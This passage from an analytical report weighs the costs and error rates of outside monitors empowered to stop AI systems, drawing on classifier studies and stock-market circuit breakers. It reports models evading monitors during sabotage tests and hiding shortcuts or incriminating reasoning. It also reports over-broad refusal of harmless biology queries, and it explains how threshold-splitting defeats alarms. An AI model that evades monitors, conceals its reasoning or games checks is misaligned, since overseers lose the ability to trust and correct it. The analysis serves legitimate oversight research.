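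Even if the monitor had missed the early signs, it could have shortened the four days OpenAI took to trace the attack. Hugging Face had evidence of the intrusion and OpenAI had records of its agents' activity, but neither company had both. An outside monitor with access to both could have compared Hugging Face's incoming connections with each AI company's outgoing connections. A match might have identified OpenAI within hours, unless the traffic had passed through other people's machines. The monitor would have needed the power to collect records from many companies, which is a smaller power than the power to stop their systems.

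The three proposals would have helped less. In the market that Tomašev and colleagues describe, every agent has a registered owner, but Hugging Face could not have looked up the owner of an intruder that presented no identifier. Gruetzemacher's categories would have been hard to apply because the incident combined coordination among many agents, which falls under accidents, with deliberate evasion of controls, which falls under attacks. Under Rosenfeld's scheme, the operators at OpenAI's data centres would have left the power on because nobody there knew anything was wrong.

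A binding stop would have mattered more if OpenAI had received a warning and let the agents continue. Nothing suggests that it would have done that in July, when it did not yet know that its agents were responsible. The alert that Olivier describes is a better example of what having software set off the stop could fix, because that warning was not followed by a stop.

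## When a false stop costs less than a missed one

A monitor that can stop other people's systems will sometimes stop them when there is no danger. Whether that is acceptable depends on the cost of a stop, the loss from a missed danger and the chance that an alarm is true. Meteorologists combine the three in a simple formula, the cost-loss rule, to decide when to act on an uncertain forecast.

### The cost-loss rule

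Call the cost of a stop C and the loss from a real danger L. Once the alarm has gone off, there is some probability p that the danger is real. A stop costs C either way. Letting the system run costs nothing if the alarm is false and L if it is true, which averages out at p × L. Stopping is therefore cheaper when C is less than p × L, or in other words when

p > C/L

If a stop costs $10 million and prevents a loss of $1 billion, C/L is 1%. Someone who acted on many alarms, each with a 1% chance of being true, would make about 99 false stops for every justified one and still break even.

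The rule assumes that a stop prevents the whole loss and does no damage beyond C. It also assumes that someone can estimate p, and that waiting a few minutes for better evidence is not an option. Under the rule, one $1 billion loss counts the same as a hundred $10 million losses, and it makes no difference who pays.

Two of these assumptions are easy to relax. If a stop prevents only a share e of the loss, it has to clear a higher threshold, C/(e × L). When agents have already passed stolen passwords to another machine, for instance, a pause might prevent only half the damage, which doubles the threshold. A stop may also do harm of its own, such as cutting off a hospital's records during an emergency. If that harm averages H per stop, the condition becomes

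p > (C + H)/(e × L)

H is an average, so it includes rare disasters. A 2% chance of causing $600 million of harm adds $12 million to the average cost of a stop.

### Two dangers in 87,600 checks

In the ten-company example, hourly checks add up to 87,600 a year. Suppose two of these checks coincide with a real danger. The monitor raises an alarm for 95% of real dangers and 0.1% of harmless checks.

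In an average year, the monitor then catches 1.9 dangers and misses 0.1. It also raises about 88 false alarms, which is 0.1% of the 87,598 harmless hours. Its precision is 1.9 out of 89.5, or about 2%. The monitor judges 999 out of 1,000 harmless hours correctly, but there are so many of them that false alarms still far outnumber real dangers.

If L is $1 billion, acting on every alarm saves money as long as each stop costs less than about $21 million. At $10 million each, a year's stops cost about $0.9 billion and prevent losses of $1.9 billion. At $50 million each, they cost about $4.5 billion and prevent the same losses, so having no monitor would be cheaper. Stops that cost $10 million each would also lose money if they prevented less than about 47% of the loss.

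These results depend on the base rate. If a real danger came once in five years instead of twice a year, precision would fall to about 0.2%, and a stop would have to cost less than about $2.2 million to be worthwhile. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own coding agents' sessions over five months. About 1,000 sessions raised an alert of moderate severity, many because staff were testing the system, and no real session reached the highest level. Records like these can show how often a monitor raises false alarms, but not how often it misses the worst dangers, because they contain no examples of them.

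The 2% is also an average, and some alarms are more convincing than others. If the monitor attached a reliable probability to each alarm, it could act only on those above C/L. For a stop that costs $50 million, it would ignore every alarm with less than a 5% chance of being true.

### How often classifiers in use get it wrong

AI companies already use classifiers, models that label activity as safe or dangerous, to block some activity automatically. These classifiers watch their own company's models, so none is an outside monitor, but their past performance gives some idea of whether a 0.1% false alarm rate and a 95% detection rate are realistic.

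One of Anthropic's classifiers looks for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that it flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a month-long trial on live traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper counts every flagged query, so some may have been real attempts. The trial also couldn't show how many real attempts went unflagged. Anthropic instead relied on paid attackers, who found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

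A second classifier works more like the monitor in the example because it judges actions. It is part of "auto mode", a setting of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and can block a risky command before the agent runs it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' work. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to steal data.

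Outside researchers got much worse results from the same system. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not. Auto mode let through 81% of the dangerous actions, partly because it doesn't check edits to files inside a project. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to their harder tasks and do not think it contradicts Anthropic's figures.

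The table puts these rates into the example, with two dangers a year and L at $1 billion.

| Source of the error rates | False alarms | Misses | False alarms a year | A stop pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example's assumptions | 0.1% | 5% | 88 | $21 million |
| Auto mode, Anthropic's real cases | 0.4% | 17% | 350 | $4.7 million |
| Auto mode, ambiguous tasks, checked actions only | 31.9% | 70.3% | 28,000 | $21,000 |

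So the same classifier could justify a stop that costs millions of dollars, or it could justify almost no stops, depending on which test better resembles the work it monitors.

Even the better figures probably overstate how accurate an outside monitor would be, because they are rates per action, and the monitor in the example reviews a whole hour of a company's logs at once. If those logs held only 1,000 actions, and each had an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, 98% of harmless hours would trigger at least one. To keep false alarms to 0.1% of harmless hours, the classifier could raise only about one per million actions.

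Error rates also change with the difficulty of the harmless work. The first version of Anthropic's weapons classifier wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions in one widely used AI exam and 26% in a harder one, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). A monitor tuned on ordinary office work might therefore repeatedly stop harmless work in a chemistry laboratory.

A classifier can also fail when people use it on a kind of material it wasn't trained to judge. *Parallax* (2026) describes a security system for agents that, at its strictest setting, blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. Fourteen of these blocks came from a classifier that was trained to spot malicious instructions in text but was used to judge actions such as writing a file or sending an email. It gave all 14 a confidence of 100%, so acting only on high-confidence alarms would not have prevented them.

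A very low false-alarm rate may even mean that a monitor isn't receiving the content it is meant to check. In a test reported in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), two text-only classifiers blocked none of 200 harmless requests and none of 100 harmful ones. The requests were sent as images, which never reached the classifiers.

Detection rates measured on one model may not hold for its successor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than the previous model to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told it to evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

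### When two monitors make the same mistake

Requiring a second monitor to agree before anything stops can reduce false alarms. If the second monitor were as accurate as the first and its errors were completely independent, both would raise a false alarm in the same check only once in a million harmless checks, or about 0.09 times a year. Precision would rise from 2% to about 95%. But missed dangers would also rise, from 0.1 to about 0.2 a year, because a miss by either monitor would prevent a justified stop.

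However, if the monitors share half of their false alarms, they still agree on about 44 false alarms a year, and precision is only about 4%. Sharing just 2% is enough to lower precision to about 50%.

The table compares several voting rules. The totals add the cost of all stops to the losses from missed dangers.

| What it takes to stop a system | Stops a year | Precision | Missed dangers a year | Total if C is $10 million | Total if C is $50 million |
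|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | – | 2 | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| One monitor | 89.5 | 2% | 0.1 | $1.0 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Either of two, independent | 177 | 1% | 0.005 | $1.8 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Both of two, independent | 1.9 | 95% | 0.2 | $0.2 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Both of two, half of false alarms shared | 45.6 | 4% | 0.2 | $0.7 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Two of three, independent | 2.2 | 88% | 0.01 | $0.04 billion | $0.13 billion |

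If either monitor can stop a system on its own, their false alarms add up. *CivicShield* (2026), which proposes a seven-layer defence for government chatbots, estimates that the system would refuse about 7.8% of legitimate queries if any layer could block a query alone. It considers that rate unacceptable for a public service.

If errors are independent, two votes out of three is by far the best rule, since it produces few false stops and few misses. But evidence suggests that AI models' errors are not independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better and compared the verdicts with trusted labels. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. The correlation between their errors was 0.56.

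Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ (rho), the number is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 provide as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

In the example, the correlation between two monitors' false alarms is almost exactly the share they have in common, so a correlation of 0.56 would be slightly worse than the half-shared case in the table. That comparison is rough because the judges were choosing between answers, and they made mistakes far more often than the monitor would raise false alarms. Rare false alarms might overlap less, or they might overlap more if they come from a few strange situations that confuse every model.

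Buying the monitors from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but the developer made almost no difference among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested. Monitors that use different types of software may also make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make decisions and found that their errors were still correlated.

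Combinations of very different monitors look more promising. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small, freely available models, but the small models were much less accurate. If a second monitor caught only two-thirds of real dangers, requiring its agreement would raise the misses in the example to about 0.7 a year. Cunningham and colleagues had more success with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity while it produces text. On attempted attacks, the verdicts of the probe and an ordinary classifier overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers, and the probe and ordinary classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone. An outside monitor could use a probe only if the companies gave it access to their models' internal activity.

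Whoever runs the monitors cannot discover shared errors by checking how often the monitors agree. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that errors leave no contradiction to detect when every model makes them consistently. Somebody has to investigate the alarms to find out which were true. Each monitor in the example raises 88 false alarms a year, so a year or two of investigations would give a fair estimate of how many they share. Shared misses are much harder to study, because each monitor misses only one danger every ten years.

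### Cheaper measures and short pauses

Another approach is to accept the false alarms and make each one cheaper. Suppose a full stop costs $50 million, too much for every alarm. Slowing the company's agents down might cost $1 million and prevent 30% of the loss. By the cost-loss rule, slowing them is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 0.3%, so a precision of 2% is enough. The total cost for the year would be about $1.5 billion, compared with $2 billion without a monitor and $4.6 billion if every alarm led to a full stop. The monitor could slow agents down on its own and stop them completely only when a second monitor agreed.

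Auto mode limits the disruption from false alarms in a similar way. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. The system stops the agent and asks a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If nobody is available, it ends the session. Anthropic argues that this makes false alarms "survivable", because each normally leads to just one retry. The method suits agents that are careless or mistaken, but it gives an agent that is trying to get around the block several more attempts.

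A short automatic pause stops everything, but a person still makes the expensive decision. Suppose the pause costs $5 million, and during it a reviewer decides whether to extend it into a full stop for another $50 million. If the reviewer correctly judges 90% of both true and false alarms, the total cost for the year is about $1.3 billion. That is less than the cost with no monitor, but much more than the cost with two independent monitors.

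The benefit disappears if the reviewer is inattentive. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. At one point, the experimenters replaced a command with an obviously dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, and among those who had already seen 50 or more prompts, only about 5% did. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. If the reviewer recognised only 13.6% of real dangers, the short pause in the example would cost about $2.2 billion a year, more than having no monitor.

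Someone reviewing an outside monitor's alarms would probably do better than that. The testers were not working on their own projects, did not know what the experiment measured and saw nothing that marked the dangerous command. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. The reviewer would get fewer than two alarms a week, each marked as an alarm. But 98 out of 100 would still be false, and the reviewer could easily start to expect that.

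One remedy is to reverse the default so that the pause continues until somebody ends it. An inattentive reviewer then causes long false stops instead of missed dangers. By the cost-loss rule, this default is better when the chance of danger is still above C/L after whatever review has taken place.

### Who pays for a stop

The calculations so far add up everyone's costs, but the people who pay for a stop are often not those it protects. A company loses revenue when its model stops, while much of the loss from a disaster falls on others. If the company would pay only a tenth of a $1 billion loss, it would accept a $10 million stop only if the chance of danger were at least 10%, even though the threshold for society is 1%. The body that runs the monitor is biased toward stopping systems too readily if the public blames it for missed dangers and it pays nothing for false stops.

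The company's lost revenue also doesn't include the harm to its users. A hospital might pay very little for a model that summarises patients' records, but losing it mid-shift could delay treatment. The harm would depend on whether staff can work without the model, and any figure for H is largely a guess.

A hospital can protect itself by keeping a second supplier ready, as long as the monitor doesn't stop both at once. All ten companies in the example have the same monitor. If they installed the same harmless software update one night and the monitor mistook it for an attack, every backup might fail together, and the ten stops could do far more than ten times the harm of one.

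Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Because the model might have helped someone develop a biological weapon, the company at first blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). As a result, people asking about symptoms or laboratory results got worse answers, even though they had nothing to do with the danger. Passing their queries to the weaker model kept C low, since they still got an answer.

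A full stop of the same model followed within days. On June 12, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including users the controls did not cover, and did not restore general access until July 1.

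The government acted on a report that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic, which is not a neutral judge, says weaker models that remained available could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the suspension prevented very little of the loss (e was close to zero), and no probability of danger could have justified it under the cost-loss rule. To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming work, which continued to inconvenience users after the models returned.

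### Whether a large enough loss justifies any stop

The threshold is C/L, so it falls towards zero as L grows. Someone who fears a catastrophe could use this to defend any number of false stops.

Taken literally, the argument makes the monitor unnecessary. In the example, the chance that a given check coincides with a real danger is 2 in 87,600, or about 0.002%, even before any alarm. If a stop costs $50 million and L exceeds about $2.2 trillion, the rule favours stopping every company at every check, so anyone who accepts those figures has a case against running the systems at all.

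Catastrophes are presumably much rarer than twice a year. For a danger that occurs once in a thousand years, acting on every alarm, at $50 million each, pays only if L is above roughly $4.6 trillion. A severe pandemic could plausibly cost that much, so the argument can't be dismissed. But if the danger occurs once in 100,000 years, L must exceed about $460 trillion, which is more than the world economy produces in three years. Nobody can tell from experience which frequency is right, so whoever makes the decision has to guess.

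Stops can also cause catastrophes themselves, for instance by cutting off software that runs a power grid. Suppose each stop has a probability h of causing a disaster as large as the one it is meant to prevent. H is then h × L, and for a stop that would prevent the whole loss, the condition becomes

p > C/L + h

The threshold never falls below h, however large L is. If a danger has a one in 100,000 chance of being real, and a stop has a one in 10,000 chance of causing an equally large disaster, then stopping is more likely to cause a disaster than to prevent one.

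False stops may also weaken the monitor's power to prevent the catastrophe later. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* models weather warnings and includes the probability q that people act on one. The average cost of issuing a warning is q × C + (1 − q) × p × L, because those who ignore it remain exposed to the loss. If q never changed, the threshold would still be C/L. But if each false alarm lowers q, the drop does more harm when L is larger. A binding stop starts with q close to 1, since companies must obey. But after 88 false stops in a year, a legislature might repeal the monitor's power, and q would drop to zero.

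The cost-loss rule gives too little weight to catastrophes because it treats one as equivalent to many small losses added together. A society can recover from a thousand expensive interruptions but may not recover from one disaster that kills a large part of its population. This is a good reason to accept more false stops than C/L alone would justify, as long as the stops are safe and reversible.

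Even when a missed stop would do more harm than a false one, that doesn't justify false stops that better technology could prevent. Anthropic defended its broad biology block by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026, two months after the launch, it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of biology queries diverted to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and research that could serve both medicine and weapons. Misuse could still be just as catastrophic, but most of the earlier diversions had done little to prevent it.

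## How people behave once they know the trigger

The cost calculations assume a monitor's error rates are fixed, as if companies would act the same whether or not an alarm could stop them. But people who know the trigger may rush to act before a stop, or count on one so much that the warning signs disappear. They may also stay just below the threshold, or set off a stop to hurt somebody else. Most of the evidence comes from stock markets and banks, because no outside monitor has yet had the power to stop AI companies.

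### Rushing to trade before a halt

A circuit breaker halts trading to calm a falling market, but traders who expect the halt have a reason to sell before it begins. In the theoretical model in Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), traders sell earlier than would otherwise suit them, which can make prices swing more and fall further. For example, a fund that had planned to spread a large sale over the afternoon may sell everything at once if the market is down 6% and a halt comes at 7%. If many funds do this, their sales push the market down to 7% and trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

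Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, explain the effect through borrowing. In their model, optimistic investors borrow to buy more shares. During a halt they could not sell, however bad the news, and might be unable to repay. So as the threshold approaches, they sell shares to reduce their borrowing, and pessimistic investors buy those shares only at a lower price. At the threshold, the price reflects the pessimists' opinion alone, even if they own little of the market's wealth.

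The circuit breaker hardly changes the chance of reaching its threshold when the market is far from it. The effect grows as the market falls, then vanishes right beside the threshold, which the market would almost certainly reach anyway. In an earlier draft, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) warn that regulators who rely on price records from before a breaker existed may severely underestimate how often it will trip, and so set the threshold too tight. Anyone who tested an AI monitor on old activity logs might make the same mistake, because nobody was reacting to its alarms when those logs were made.

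The researchers also examined trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that as the market came closer to a halt, prices swung more, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. This fits the model, but large falls make investors nervous with or without a breaker, so this pattern alone cannot show how much of the turmoil the breaker caused.

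### China's four days with a circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on January 4, the first trading day under the rule. It reached the second only seven minutes after trading resumed.

Before the market opened the next day, the securities regulator's spokesman, Deng Ge, defended the circuit breaker in a statement printed in Science and Technology Daily's *证监会发声明回应大股东减持、熔断机制* (2016). He said it had given investors some time to cool off and that the market needed time to adapt to a new rule.

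Two days later, the index was down 5% by 9:42 a.m., twelve minutes after the opening. Trading was due to resume at 9:57, according to HKEX's *關於實施指數熔斷的公告* (2016). This time the index took only one minute to extend its loss to 7%, DW reported, so the market closed for the day after about 13 minutes of trading. The exchanges announced the same day that they would suspend the breaker. Deng now said that its negative effect had outweighed its positive effect, but denied that it was the main reason for the slump, according to Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016).

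Analysts told Reuters that China's thresholds were too low and too close together. After the first halt, a further move of only two percentage points would close the market for the day, so anyone who still wanted to sell had to hurry. In the United States, the first two thresholds are six points apart, and the second triggers only another short halt. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the borrowing model, said China needed a wider band than the United States because its share prices normally move more.

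But the market might have fallen 7% on those two days anyway, and researchers disagree about the breaker's effect. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and led to more volatility and speculation. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* finds no magnet effect between the two thresholds. Individual Chinese shares also have daily price limits, and *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examines a small group of shares that rose to their upper limits while the market collapsed. By one measure, the magnet effect of those limits was six times as strong when the market was close to triggering the market-wide breaker.

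The wider evidence is also mixed. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists 33 studies, of which 21 found the effect and 12 did not. One of the 21 found that traders on the New York Stock Exchange in 1997 cancelled many buy orders in the nine minutes before the Dow neared its threshold. One of the 12, *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018), examined 3,271 short interruptions on two European trading venues. A study of US Treasury bond futures found a mild opposite effect, with prices tending to move away from the limit. Most of the studies cover single shares or futures because market-wide halts are rare, and researchers cannot observe how the same day would have gone without a breaker. The magnet effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain and probably depends on the breaker's design.

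An AI monitor could cause a similar rush if people saw a stop coming and could gain by acting first. A company might hurry to release a product, or its customers might start long tasks early. The market for AI agents that Tomašev and colleagues propose would be especially vulnerable, because a sudden rise in transactions is one of its triggers. Agents that hurried to finish before a pause would make the pause more likely. A trigger that stops a model in training as soon as the model reaches the internet does not have this problem, because the model cannot approach it gradually.

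Some people might move their work instead. Subrahmanyam also modelled a halt that covers both a main market and a smaller one. In his model, traders shift to the smaller market, so prices become steadier in the main market and more volatile in the smaller one. Similarly, if risky AI work moved to companies outside the monitor's reach, the monitored companies would seem safer, but the total danger might be the same.

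### When an expected rescue hides the danger

A warning sign can also become less reliable because people expect somebody to act on it. Investors often know things about a bank that its supervisor does not, so a fall in the bank's share price can seem a sensible trigger for the supervisor to step in. But Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009) point out in *Market-Based Corrective Actions* that the price also reflects what investors expect the supervisor to do.

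In a simplified version of their model, a rescue adds 20 to the value of a bank's shares. It also takes the supervisor time and effort, so it is worthwhile only if the shares would otherwise be worth less than 60. Investors know every bank's true condition and expect the supervisor to make the right decision.

| Value of the shares without a rescue | Right decision | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rescue | 50 |
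| 50 | Rescue | 70 |
| 70 | No rescue | 70 |
| 90 | No rescue | 90 |

The second and third banks both have a share price of 70, but only the second needs help. If the supervisor does nothing, investors stop expecting a rescue and the second bank's price falls to 50. The fall shows that the bank needs help, which makes a rescue likely and raises the price to 70 again. Every price between 60 and 80 is ambiguous in this way.

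The supervisor can solve the problem with information of its own. If its examiners can estimate the value of the shares to within 8, their estimate will be between 42 and 58 for the second bank and between 62 and 78 for the third. The price narrows the possibilities to these two, and the estimate shows which is correct. But if the examiners can be wrong by 15, an estimate of 60 fits both banks. The largest possible error has to be less than half of what a rescue adds, or less than 10 in this example. If the error can be larger, the model has no stable price, which Bond and colleagues interpret as a breakdown in trading.

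Announcing a rule in advance does not help. If the supervisor commits to acting on the share price alone, it will make some wrong decisions across a range of bank values at least as wide as the effect of a rescue, which is 20 in the example.

Bond and colleagues suggest several other remedies. Watching the prices of both shares and debt helps only if the supervisor's own information is fairly good. Publishing the examiners' findings before trading begins has the same limit, and banks might respond by giving examiners less access. The most powerful remedy is a market in bets on whether the supervisor will step in. A bet that pays 1 after a rescue and 0 otherwise would trade at 1 for the second bank and at 0 for the third. The supervisor could then tell the two banks apart without any information of its own, as long as everyone can verify whether a rescue took place.

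There is some evidence that investors think this way. Bond and colleagues cite a 2001 study by DeYoung and others, which found that the price of weaker banks' debt rose after unexpectedly bad examination results. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) shows that acting on prices can also reduce speculators' incentive to trade on what they know, which may make prices even less informative.

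An AI monitor that reads activity logs is less exposed to this problem, because an agent's actions look the same whether or not anyone expects a stop. It would be more exposed if it relied on other people's judgement of the danger, as reflected in the price of insurance against AI accidents, for example. Insurers who trusted the monitor to stop every serious incident early might charge a dangerous company no more than a safe one. Engineers might also stop reporting their worries because they assumed the monitor had noticed the same things, and the monitor might miss the danger if it took their silence as a sign of safety.

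### Staying just below the threshold

A company that changes its behaviour to avoid a stop is gaming the monitor only if it changes what the monitor measures but leaves the danger the same. If it slows its agents down to stay under a speed limit, and slower agents are safer, the limit has worked.

A company might stay below the AI Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold by dividing its business between several firms, unless the law counted their combined revenue. It might also try to avoid the bill's requirements by describing risky work as testing, which the bill excludes.

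Splitting work between accounts can hide it from a monitor too. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when one account makes more than 50 suspicious requests in an hour. Ten accounts that make 40 each would raise no alarm, though together they make 400. The monitor could add up the requests of all accounts with the same owner, but only if it knew who owned each account.

A company can also keep fewer records, or avoid looking closely at the ones it has. The federal bill gives companies a reason not to find out about an incident, because the 15 days for reporting it begin when the company becomes aware of it. A monitor could treat missing records as grounds for a stop, but an ordinary software fault that interrupts the records could then halt a harmless system. A milder rule would restrict what agents may do until the records resume.

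Nobody has measured how often AI companies would do any of this, but an accident at Google shows how a penalty can hide the behaviour it is meant to reduce. AI models sometimes take shortcuts, such as getting a good score without properly doing the task. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%. But the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement.

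Training favours whatever escapes the penalty, and leaving a shortcut out of the reasoning was one way to escape it. The model could learn to do this without knowing about a threshold or planning to deceive anyone. Google cites the accident to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This was a single training run, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

A company could make an outside monitor less effective without meaning to cheat. If the company trained its next model to avoid alarms, and the monitor relied on written reasoning, the model might learn to leave the incriminating parts out of that reasoning. The body that runs the monitor could forbid companies to train on its verdicts, but they would then lose useful examples of what a model should not do. They could still use the verdicts to repair software or remove permissions that an agent does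 not need.

### Stops that somebody provokes

Anyone who can trigger a binding stop has power over the system it stops. A false alarm at an AI company could cut off thousands of customers, whereas a prank with an escalator's emergency button stops only that escalator.

Traders seem to have exploited market limits in a similar way. Sifat and Mohamad cite a 2003 study that found suspicious trading near the thresholds in the French market. In a 2019 study, large investors tended to push shares towards their upper price limit and sell them the next day. But exchanges may use price limits to discourage manipulation, and Sifat and Mohamad say researchers have hardly explored whether the limits do more to discourage it or to encourage it.

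An attacker might forge an order to stop. The obvious defence is a digital signature, which lets the recipient check who sent a message. An order that affects all ten companies in the example could require signatures from two separate bodies, though waiting for the second would delay a justified stop. But a signature proves only where an order came from, so it doesn't protect against someone using false evidence to mislead the monitor into sending a wrong order.

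A rival might supply the evidence that triggers a shutdown. It would not have to lie, because a true report of a minor weakness might be enough. In June 2026, the US government restricted two Anthropic models because outsiders had found a way around their safeguards. According to Perez, the government disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic disputed the danger but still had to withdraw the models.

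Penalties can discourage false reports if they are large enough. Call the rival's gain from a stop G, the chance of catching it q and the penalty F. A false report does not pay if

q × F > G

If a rival would gain $2 million from a false report and has a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $20 million to deter it. A penalty that large might also discourage honest people from reporting, so it should apply only to those who knew their report was false. Proving what they knew would be difficult, which lowers the chance of punishment and so requires an even larger penalty.

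Rivals could ruin a monitor by provoking false alarms, even if it still judged ordinary activity as well as before. In the example, the monitor raises about 90 alarms a year, of which 2% are true. If rivals provoked five more false alarms a week, it would raise about 350 a year, of which only about 0.5% would be true. If each stop costs $10 million and a stop after a true alarm prevents a $1 billion loss, at least 1% of alarms must be true to justify stopping systems.

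An attacker might also block the channel that carries the monitor's signals. If a system halts whenever it loses contact with the monitor, as OpenAI's jobs do when Control Room fails, the attacker can stop it by blocking the channel. If the system keeps running, the attacker can prevent a justified stop. The safer choice depends on what the system does. A system that manages a hospital's records, for example, might continue for a while with fewer permissions.

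The American debate already includes the fear that stopping powers could do more harm than the systems they control, as in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). The risk is greatest when one signal can stop many companies' systems at once. A separate channel for each company would limit the damage from a forged order, but would not help if all the channels relied on the same misled monitor.

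### More signals and less predictable thresholds

Using several signals makes a monitor harder to fool, but the protection depends on how they are combined. If the monitor requires two signals before it stops a system, a company can avoid a stop by hiding from just one of them, whereas if either signal is enough, an attacker can provoke a stop by faking just one. Slowing the system down on one signal and stopping it fully only on both would limit the harm from either kind of deception.

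Changing what a trigger measures may weaken the magnet effect. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds that the effect is weaker when a halt depends on how much prices swing instead of how far they have fallen. Chen proposes that regulators look for more direct evidence that trading has become disorderly. Neither idea removes the problem entirely, because traders may learn to anticipate the new trigger too. Sifat and Mohamad raise this objection to a proposed warning measure based on signs that some traders know more than others.

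Another option is to make the threshold unpredictable. Sifat and Mohamad report that Subrahmanyam later suggested adding some randomness to trading halts, so that traders could not time their withdrawal from the market. An AI monitor could do the same. If it always stops an agent at 100 suspicious requests an hour, a company can let each agent make 99. If the monitor picks a new threshold between 80 and 120 each hour, an agent that makes 99 requests has a nearly even chance of being stopped, so a cautious company would keep each agent below 80.

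The drawback is the same as with a monitor whose verdicts vary from run to run. A company could lose customers to a rival that had behaved no better, in this case because of a random number. The company also could not check whether the number was random, or whether the monitor had set a lower threshold for it than for its rivals.

A fixed, secret threshold avoids chance but creates other inequalities. A large company that has been through many stops can work out roughly where the threshold is, while a newcomer has to guess. A former employee of the monitor may know it exactly. A stopped company would struggle to challenge the decision, because it would not know what it had done too much of. Traders accept circuit breakers partly because they can calculate the thresholds themselves, which secrecy would prevent.

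Economic theory offers no simple rule about how much to reveal, because the effect depends on which information is published and how people can use it. In the bank model, publishing its findings helps the supervisor interpret prices. But Bond and Goldstein, in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, conclude that a government does best to limit transparency in some respects.

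There is little reason to keep simple triggers secret. A company that knows its model must not reach the internet during training can block access, and it cannot allow even partial access without breaking the rule. Secrecy is more useful when a monitor combines many small signs into a weighted score, because a company that knew the weights could adjust its agents' behaviour to keep the score low.

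The monitor could publish what conduct it forbids and keep secret only how it detects violations, just as drivers know the speed limit though the police don't announce every check. To prevent favouritism, it could give its thresholds in advance to an independent auditor, who would check after each stop that it had applied them. If the monitor stopped a company's AI agents for collecting passwords, the company would learn which passwords they had collected and why that broke the rules, but not how many they could have collected before triggering the alarm.

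## Who controls the monitor, and whom it comes to serve

A company that cannot fool a monitor may try to influence the people who run it. Capture, which seldom requires bribery, occurs when the monitor or its overseers come to serve that company, a government or some other interest instead of the public.

### How capture happens

Suppose the ten AI companies in the example pay for their own monitor, and the largest contributes 40% of the budget. That company could influence the monitor without making any threats, because the monitor's director knows how much money would be lost if the company stopped paying. Public funding would remove this dependence but make the monitor depend on the legislators who vote on its budget.

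Relying on the companies for information can have a similar effect. The monitor's staff need the companies' logs and often need the companies' engineers to explain them. After a few years, the staff may see incidents the way the engineers do. A company can also answer a friendly monitor more quickly than it would a hostile one.

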